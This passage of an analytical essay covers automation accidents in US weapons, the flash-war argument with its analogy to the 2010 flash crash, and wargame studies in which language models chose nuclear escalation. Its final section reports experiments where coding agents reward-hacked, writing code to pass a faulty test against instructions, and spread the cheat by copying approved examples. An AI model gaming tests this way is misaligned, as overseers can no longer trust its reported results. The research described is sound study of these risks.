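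Ding's argument is stronger for the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on August 21, 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew members in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The controls were on touch screens, which gave less physical feedback than mechanical throttles, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

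Many of these problems were predictable. The Navy had modernized the system without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. Crews regularly turned off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. In a Navy survey after the collision, most sailors preferred mechanical controls. But the other theories also explain part of what happened. Allowing each propeller to be controlled from a different place added needless complexity, and the crew was exhausted and poorly trained.

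The *McCain* collision also counts against an idea from research on high-reliability organizations, that experienced operators can make a system safer by departing from procedure. The ship's captain often used the backup mode because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards, and his use of it contributed to the collision.

### Ding's verdict on the Patriots

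Ding counts three Patriot incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, while Scharre counts two in 11. Scharre's 11 are the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles and the two shootdowns. Ding adds the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar, which the Defense Science Board also listed as fratricide. Because the plane fired in that case, two out of 11 better measures how often a Patriot launch hit the wrong target. The F-16 attack is still relevant to identification failures, but 12 is too small a denominator for those, since pilots reported that Patriot radars regularly locked onto friendly planes without either side firing.

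Ding judges that normal accident theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because interference between radars could create "ghost tracks" that developers would have struggled to predict. But a reporter who was with a Patriot unit during the war described operators seeing missiles, some of which did not exist, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Crews could therefore have learned about false tracks before the April 2 shootdown, though perhaps not about how one might combine with automatic firing.

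The other failures mostly support Ding's argument. Operational tests had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training. The waterfall process helps explain this, because the Army and the main contractor, Raytheon, had postponed much of the testing with users until the design was almost complete.

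Hawley's account supports both theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but also "incidents waiting to happen," and he too criticizes the waterfall process. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigation read it and told him it had predicted everything. Hawley says experts in his field can predict what kinds of error people will make with automation, but not when or how often. This view is more useful than calling such accidents either foreseeable or unforeseeable, because a military can prepare for a kind of error without knowing the exact sequence of events that will produce it.

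### The Kabul airlift

Ding's fourth case is a success: the software the US Air Force used to schedule flights in and out of Kabul's airport during the evacuation of August 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had built it through repeated testing with users instead of the waterfall process. The evacuation moved more than 120,000 people and involved 2,627 flights, which was more than the software could handle, and the software began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours, engineers had made several repairs with advice from its users. The unit's head told Ding that the repairs would have been impossible if users had first seen the software when it was finished.

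Ding attributes the result to this way of developing software and thinks the older theories cannot fully account for it. But normal accident theory can explain it simply, by slack. Engineers had hours to repair a scheduling tool, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute to decide about the Tornado. Good contact with users surely helped, but only because there was time to act on their advice. Ding also notes that a failure would probably have had different consequences. A plane might have taken off without refueling support and had to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers, which is serious but less so than launching a missile at an airliner.

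### Limits of the four cases

Ding made his task harder by choosing accidents that others had used as examples of the older theories. But his three accidents with waterfall software and one success without it are not a representative sample. The waterfall process was so common in the American military that it must also have produced many systems that never had a serious accident. To show that it raises the risk of accidents, researchers would need to compare accident rates among similar systems developed in different ways. Ding suggests that this may become possible as the Navy moves systems such as Aegis to continuous development.

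All four cases are American, because Ding had access to American records and interviewees. Other countries buy and operate weapons differently. Only the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases involved weapons firing at the wrong target. The *McCain*'s problem was steering, and the Kabul software was a planning tool.

It is also uncertain how far these cases apply to AI. The AI Incident Database includes the F/A-18 shootdown as *Incident 445* and describes the Patriot as an AI system, but Ding presents his cases as older software that offers lessons for AI. The difference between such software and AI matters most when someone has to correct an error. The British inquiry could identify the rule that matched the Tornado and recommend a narrower one, but a neural network has no such rule to edit. Retraining it might remove one error and introduce others, and its mistakes may look strange to people. Scharre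 cites an experiment in which networks identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

We also cannot apply the failure rates of these older weapons to modern AI systems. A modern classifier might recognize aircraft much better than the Patriot did in 2003, or it might fail more often in conditions unlike its training data. Ding accepts that his remedy, continuous updating, may not suit the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear command and control.

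The lessons about people and procurement apply more directly because they depend less on how the software classifies a target. An operator with one minute to judge a high-confidence recommendation faces much the same problem whether it comes from written rules or a neural network. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned. He observed that promoters of newer automation nonetheless tend to assume that experience with older systems no longer applies.

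## The flash-war argument and its analogy with financial markets

The Patriot shootdowns ended because American commanders could stop their own launchers from firing. They would have had much less control if the enemy's weapons had also been automated and each side's fire had triggered more from the other. The extreme case is a *flash war*, a hypothetical conflict that interacting automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the *flash crash*, a sudden market collapse that automated trading causes or makes worse. Most of the evidence for the argument also comes from markets.

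### How the argument works

*Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for diplomats, listed strategic stability among the questions that autonomous weapons raise (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015). Strategic stability means that neither rival feels pressure to start or escalate a war it does not deliberately want. Scharre's February 2016 report added the comparison with stock trading, and in April he spoke on risk and strategic stability at a UNIDIR event. The same month, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made a similar case in a blog post, *Speed Kills* (2016).

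The argument starts from secrecy. Trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, and armies have even more reason to hide theirs. As Scharre points out, a rival who can predict an algorithm can also exploit it. An army can therefore test its drones against its own guess about the enemy's software, but not against the software itself. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms of drones deployed close together during a crisis. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden maneuver or a malfunction might cause one swarm to react as if under attack. The other would have a split second to evade or shoot back. The Arms Control Association's 2016 article *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* had already warned that nobody could test or foresee such a sequence of events.

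Altmann and Sauer's simplest example comes from bookselling. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist who watched the price rise, worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, so as to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and planned to buy it from the first seller if an order came in. Each rule made some sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price in every round by

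0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The programs went through about one round a day, so the rise took weeks and one of the sellers eventually noticed, but at 100 rounds a second it would have taken about half a second.

The same arithmetic applies to weapons. If one side's software answers each attack with *a* times as much force and the other's with *b* times as much, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is greater than one. It dies out when the product is less than one, as it would if both sides always answered with less force than they received. Secrecy matters because neither side can calculate the product without knowing the other's rule.

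People could interrupt an escalating exchange if they had time, but competition for speed tends to exclude them. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), people in or on the loop become a liability once combat demands reactions faster than a human's. Horowitz's talk *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which has nearly the same title as his 2019 article, examines how this could affect arms races and deterrence. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep only general oversight and the decisions that can be delayed by some seconds or minutes without causing defeat.

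The last step in the argument is that regulators can halt trading for everyone on a stock exchange, but no one has that power over a war. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) brought this contrast to a wider audience, and in a talk about the book he said, "There is no referee to call time-out in war." An article in Foreign Policy (2018) also noted that battlefields lack the fail-safes of stock markets.

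Altmann and Sauer connect flash wars with normal accidents, and the theory fits closely in some ways, since the interactions are hidden and the systems have no slack. But Perrow came to doubt that the theory suited loose connections between separate systems. A flash war would require two military systems, built separately by enemies, to behave like one tightly coupled system. Swarms a few hundred meters apart might do that, but it is much less obvious that two armed forces would if they were separated by a border, distance and several layers of command.

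Proponents differ on where a flash war could happen. In the same talk, Scharre called a physical flash war "probably not that plausible," because ships and vehicles move slowly enough for people to begin to react. Scharre worried more about cyberspace, where programs can attack and respond within milliseconds. Altmann and Sauer limit their scenario to rivals who both have autonomous weapons.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe a less direct danger. A government that expects to lose a conventional war at machine speed may put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch without asking permission, or plan to strike first. These steps would make nuclear war more likely even if the enemy's machines were slower than the government feared. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it assumes only that leaders believe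 a runaway exchange between machines could happen.

Horowitz and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of unintended escalation. In *accidental* escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for instance because a weapon malfunctions. In *inadvertent* escalation, it acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses the other side's red line. In *catalytic* escalation, a third party sets two rivals against each other, perhaps by hacking one side's drone. Flash-war scenarios mostly concern the first kind, but an autonomous weapon that hit a command center used for both conventional and nuclear forces could cause the second.

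### Stanislav Petrov as a fail-safe

The usual example of what machines might fail to do is a decision by Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty on September 26, 1983, at the Soviet satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system reported five incoming missiles with its highest level of confidence. Soviet doctrine required Petrov to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He thought that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he suspected an error in the new computer system. He reported a malfunction, and the satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

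Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and said he had "a funny feeling in my gut." He used knowledge the software lacked, in this case what a first strike would probably look like, but his decision doesn't show how often people will do so. Another officer with the same doubts might have followed doctrine, and Scharre notes that nobody knows what headquarters would have done with the report. The Patriot operators in 2003 were also there to catch the computer's mistakes, but they approved the shot at the Tornado.

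The Petrov incident is also better evidence about early warning than about fighting between machines. It differed from a flash war because a single automated system misread the weather, no American system was reacting to it, and Petrov had minutes rather than milliseconds to respond.

The satellites had measured a flash of light, but Petrov's screen showed a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if it had shown only a flash, Petrov would have had to interpret the signal himself, which takes longer but discourages automation bias. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw.

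AI could make such errors harder to catch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Years of good performance in peacetime could lead a government to employ fewer watch officers, or lead an officer in Petrov's position to defer to the machine. Horowitz adds that AI could also help, because a system that recognized a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and might relieve the pressure to act on a false warning.

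Software can also encourage escalation slowly. In the same period the KGB ran a computer program, VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to show when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then strengthened those fears. More time would not have solved this problem, because people already had plenty of time to question VRYAN.

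### What happened on May 6, 2010

The financial half of the analogy is the crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10% of its value, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September.

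They traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. It set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program's sales target each minute was 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. When trading volume doubled, the program sold twice as fast, even if there were no new buyers.

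The regulators reconstructed what followed (times are for New York):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program begins selling in a market already nervous about European government debt |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought many of the contracts, start selling too, and the price drops by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
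| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The exchange of 27,000 contracts is the clearest sign of trading programs producing misleading signals for one another. Traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, but the selling program counted each sale as more volume and kept selling at the same pace. Meanwhile, many firms' systems stopped trading because price movements were too abnormal. With so few real buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

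People have disputed this account. The company that runs the futures exchange objected that the sale made up only about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with *spoofing*, which means placing large orders and canceling them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders about supply. The CFTC's head of enforcement called Sarao's conduct "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance" that helped bring about the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea does not establish that spoofing caused the crash, and he had spoofed on many other days when no crash followed.

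Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the records of individual trading accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but did make it worse. Scharre thinks a combination of several causes is most likely, as in other normal accidents. That seems right for the sequence in the table, since no single rule was very strange and nobody seems to have expected the combination. Sarao's part, however large it was, doesn't fit the theory as well, because it was deliberate. This makes the crash a more worrying precedent for a flash war, because an enemy would have far stronger motives than Sarao to provoke someone else's algorithms.

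### Circuit breakers and the crashes since

The five-second pause was triggered by a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too quickly. The pause gave buyers time to return and, in Perrow's terms, added slack to a tightly coupled system.

After 2010 American regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares, and later also blocked trades too far from a share's recent average price. Trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. These market-wide limits halted trading on four days in March 2020, when investors were reacting to the pandemic, and the market reopened each time.

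Circuit breakers can also backfire, as Perrow would have expected of a safety device. On August 24, 2015, exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them. Many of the halts affected funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price these funds while some of the shares were not trading either. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. Falling share prices triggered it on two of its first four days, closing the market early, and many observers thought the pre-announced limit had given investors a reason to rush to sell before a halt could stop them.

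Sudden crashes have continued, though people set off some of the best known. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London entered a wrong figure, and the bank's systems sold about $1.4 billion of European shares before he canceled the order. In October 2025, after President Donald Trump threatened China with new tariffs, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money in about a day, and these sales pushed prices down further. Like a battlefield, and unlike the New York Stock Exchange, cryptocurrency trading has no market-wide circuit breaker. The cascade there was larger than the one Citigroup's error caused.

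Most of the programs in these cases followed fixed rules. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which trading programs learn from experience. The programs learned to collude, competing less so that all of them earned more, without communicating or being instructed to do so. This supports the claim that learning systems can interact in ways their owners did not plan. But the result was stable and profitable, not a crash. Unpredictable interactions might also make rival weapons more cautious, a possibility that has received little attention in the flash-war literature.

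### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Some differences make a flash war worse than a flash crash. Exchanges could cancel the absurd trades of May 6, and most prices recovered within half an hour. A missile strike is irreversible, and the side that suffers it may want revenge even after learning it was a mistake. Regulators can also learn quickly from markets, which handle enormous numbers of trades every day and have small crashes often enough to study. Armed forces rarely confront each other with their newest weapons, so they would have few small flash wars to learn from before a large one.

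Another difference makes a flash war less likely. In the 2010 flash crash, firms that switched off their trading programs made the crash worse, because a market needs buyers. In a battle, a side that stops firing usually reduces the fighting. Each government can therefore act partly as its own circuit breaker, although stopping first may put it at a disadvantage. Scharre recommends this when he says that militaries will have to build their own fail-safes.

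Physical weapons also need time to reach their targets. Altmann and Sauer point out that during the Cold War, bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. People used that time to check false alarms. Small drones fly much more slowly than missiles but may start from much closer, so distance matters as much as the speed of the software.

The largest difference is political, because a war continues only if governments keep fighting, whereas a market crash ends when the trades do. Two swarms could destroy each other in seconds, but the leaders on both sides would still have to decide how to respond. Machines could start a *flash incident* on their own, but in most circumstances they could not turn it into a war without help from people.

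### How rarely wars begin by accident

History partly supports this objection. Horowitz and colleagues worry about escalation but write that there are no known instances of accidental war. Accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation.

They also cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) counted preemptive wars, which states start because they believe the enemy is about to attack. If fear and time pressure often pushed states into war, such wars should be common. Reiter found only three among the 67 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that attacking first is politically damaging, so leaders usually prefer to wait even when striking would help them militarily. Horowitz similarly argues about AI that leaders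 want to control how a conflict escalates, whereas many predictions of nuclear danger assume they would give up that control.

Supporters of the flash-war argument could reply in several ways. Reiter's three cases include the First World War, and a cause that operates once in a century is still worth preventing if it can kill millions. The mobilization timetables of 1914 are also the closest historical parallel to machine speed. The record comes from a time when people made almost every decision to fire, so it may be a poor guide to weapons that fire without human approval. Reiter also counted how wars began, but a flash war could be a sudden escalation within a war that governments had already chosen, when they are less likely to treat an attack as an accident.

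The last reply seems the strongest to me as a matter of logic—

it does not require machines to drag a peaceful government into war. It also narrows the claim. The danger is greatest when two nuclear powers are already fighting, their conventional and nuclear command systems overlap, and leaders have minutes to interpret an attack that neither of them ordered. Researchers have since used wargames to study how people and AI systems behave in such crises.

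### Proposed safeguards

Altmann and Sauer want a treaty that bans weapons from choosing and attacking targets without human control. Like the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, it would prohibit a practice rather than a technology. They admit that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely controlled one and a government could change the software minutes after an inspection. They therefore suggest a "glass box" in each weapon that securely records its sensor data and the operator's commands, so that investigators could check afterward whether a person had chosen the target.

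They also consider a narrower agreement, in which the leading powers would keep their swarms apart and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. But this agreement would address flash war more directly than a general ban, because distance creates slack. If two swarms stay 50 kilometers apart and each can fly at 100 kilometers an hour, they need 15 minutes to meet even if both advance. Commanders could use that time to recall them, unless the enemy had jammed their communications.

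Hotlines are useful once people have time to talk. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis. Scharre points out that in a case like Petrov's, the Soviets could have called to ask whether the United States had launched, but an American denial would have meant nothing, because an attacker would have denied it too. A hotline is more promising as a way to prevent a second exchange after a clash between drones, when both governments can see what happened and one of them wants to explain that it was a mistake.

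Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. It would give armed forces a regular forum for sharing information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Governments are more likely to accept such measures than a ban, which would require them to give up much more. The measures would not reveal the algorithms themselves, but rivals could at least learn what behavior to expect and which maneuvers to avoid.

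Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to human control the same year, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

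The value of such promises depends on which decisions they cover. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. In most accounts, once someone had activated it in a crisis, it would pass the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command. A human would still make the final decision, so Perimeter would satisfy a simple rule about human control. But the officers would have little information beyond the system's output. The American wording is better because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order to fire.

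Perimeter may also have had a calming effect. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, because they could trust that retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a similar argument from the American strategists Lowther and McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." The same paper gives the main objection, which is that the system could fail and that nobody has enough data on nuclear war to train it well.

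Horowitz expects a country's decision on whether to automate its retaliatory forces to depend mostly on whether it trusts them to survive a first strike. A government with well-hidden submarines can wait and check a warning. One that fears losing its forces in the first minutes has a stronger reason to automate, and each step its rivals take toward finding its missiles adds to that fear. If Horowitz is right, leaving a rival's retaliatory forces secure may do more to keep people in control of them than a promise to keep humans in the loop.

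## Wargames and experiments with interacting AI systems

The flash-war argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: that automated systems escalate conflicts, that an error in one system spreads to others, and that machine speed leaves people no time to correct either problem. Researchers have tried to study these claims with wargames and controlled experiments, but a result about one claim can be mistaken for support for another. For example, a language model that launches nuclear weapons in a turn-based game may have been under no time pressure, so the result is evidence for the first claim but does not necessarily support the third.

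### People in command of fast machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, describes a wargame about AI and autonomous weapons. Players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how autonomously their systems operated. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

This result is directly relevant to the claim about speed. It also suggests a motive that the flash-war argument mostly leaves out, since RAND's players changed the settings partly to influence their opponents. If a government shows resolve by giving up some control, the loss of slack makes the signal convincing, and it would lose a bargaining tool by promising to keep humans in the loop. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

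One game can show that inadvertent escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. In any game about future weapons, the designers have to decide how fast the weapons react and what they do, so the result partly depends on those choices. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, sometimes giving players a chance to override their machines and sometimes not. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended more games.

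### Language models as heads of state

By 2024 researchers could use language models as the players in wargames. The US Defense Department had tested five such models for military planning in 2023, according to press reports. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of five models and three opening situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150.

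They sorted actions into six levels of severity, *x*, and gave each action a score of

2^x − 4

De-escalation (level 1) scored −2, posturing (level 3) scored 4 and a nuclear attack (level 6) scored 60. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over a game. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose them 7% of the time.

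These models are long obsolete, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers ran them. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with a small Mistral model, running each version ten times. When they lowered the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01, the average score fell by 48%. When they instead asked each nation to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting, the score fell by 57% and there were no nuclear attacks.

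Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But they gave the calming instruction to all eight nations, whereas a real government can instruct only its own model. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, an adversary's instructions might increase it just as easily.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable opponents in a more direct contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

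On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions that Payne had ranked from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the ranking.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that are threats. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

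GPT-5.2 chose an action at the level of nuclear use or above in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne concluded that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The deadline was a final turn, after which the side with more territory won, and it did not limit thinking time. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or almost 1,200 for each decision. The games therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how models act when they are about to lose, but they did not test the effects of machine speed.

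Payne also built in accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

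GPT-5.2 had left itself too little room for error, and so had Claude, which never reached all-out war. Claude made strategic nuclear threats, two steps below the top of the ranking, in nine of its 14 games. Suppose that it made one such threat in each of the nine, that each had a 10% chance of an accident, and that accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely. Two-thirds of the accidents would then end in all-out war, a risk of 6.7% per threat. The chance of at least one such war in nine threats would be

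1 − (1 − 0.067)^9 ≈ 46%

Luck may therefore explain much of Claude's record. Payne chose the accident rate, so the games cannot show how often real accidents would happen. However, the models repeatedly chose positions from which a single accident could be catastrophic.

### Whether the model or the game escalates

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much.

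Some of the briefings also came close to recommending nuclear attack. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action." Another briefing described the alternative as national annihilation and included the line "all options must be considered." The tournament's three all-out wars all happened in these two scenarios. Human players with the same instructions might have launched too, but the tournament included none for comparison.

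Payne answers part of this objection by pointing out that models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show that models in general would escalate this much in a game with other incentives.

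*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, without an opponent or a score. The models recommended one of a few options in scenarios written by experts, and the researchers repeated the questions with different real countries as the decision-maker. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

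The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one. Reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% per decision. Repetition explains part of the gap, and differences in opponents, scoring and briefings may explain the rest.

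In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, changed the design of the game. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could describe any move they liked and set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country's player to resolve the dispute on the country's own terms, nuclear attacks followed.

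They ran each version only a few times, so they present this as a hypothesis. The four designs differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who set the aims | Available moves | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | The designers | 27 listed actions | Rare, except for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | The designers, who also scored the game | 30 listed actions | Up to 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | The scenario, with no score | Five options in a single decision | Under 2% of answers |
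| League and Dawson | The players at first, then the designers for one side | Free choice | Only after one side received an aim |

Rivera and colleagues also supplied the aims and a list of moves, yet most of their models hardly ever used nuclear weapons. Supplying aims and moves is therefore not enough to explain Payne's result, although Rivera's models were also much older. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only the aims and the kind of moves. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence supports the narrower claim that some models will use nuclear weapons when a game gives them a strong reason to.

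Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. A simulated crisis that resembles the Cold War could have the same problem, and more runs would not reveal it, because every copy of a model has the same tendencies.

In all these simulations, the model's choice counted as the government's choice. Nobody played an adviser who objected or an officer like Petrov who doubted the warning. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over nuclear use, so a model is more likely to influence a decision through advice. Their less dramatic finding, that models answer inconsistently, is more useful for judging that role. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation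 questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, a disagreement that an official who asked only once would not see.

### How cheating spread among coding agents

Experiments on groups of agents provide better evidence about whether failures spread, because researchers can change what one agent sees and compare the results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass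 the faulty test.

The experiments included 20,111 agents, although Vaid counted an agent again in each round it worked. Most of them used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. What the record contained made a large difference:

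| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so only the large differences between them are informative. Those differences suggest that a cheat spreads because agents seem to treat the label as permission and because they can see a working method in the code. The second reason would explain why rejection gave so little protection. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but teammates could still read the others.

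The automatic check was a safeguard against bad code, but it caused trouble because its approval made other agents more likely to cheat. Even explaining the check could do harm. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so.

Vaid then tested whether one cheat could spread through a larger organization, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code in every network, which left 191 free to choose. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later where the honest agents gave no warnings, but was 12% at the end where they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of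 the others.

Copying cannot explain all of this. The planted cheater's six neighbors were about 3% of the 191 free agents, so copying it could account for at most three of the 11 percentage points in the first round. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when shown an empty record. Some of the cheating in the networks was probably a shared response to the same faulty test and would have happened without the planted cheater.

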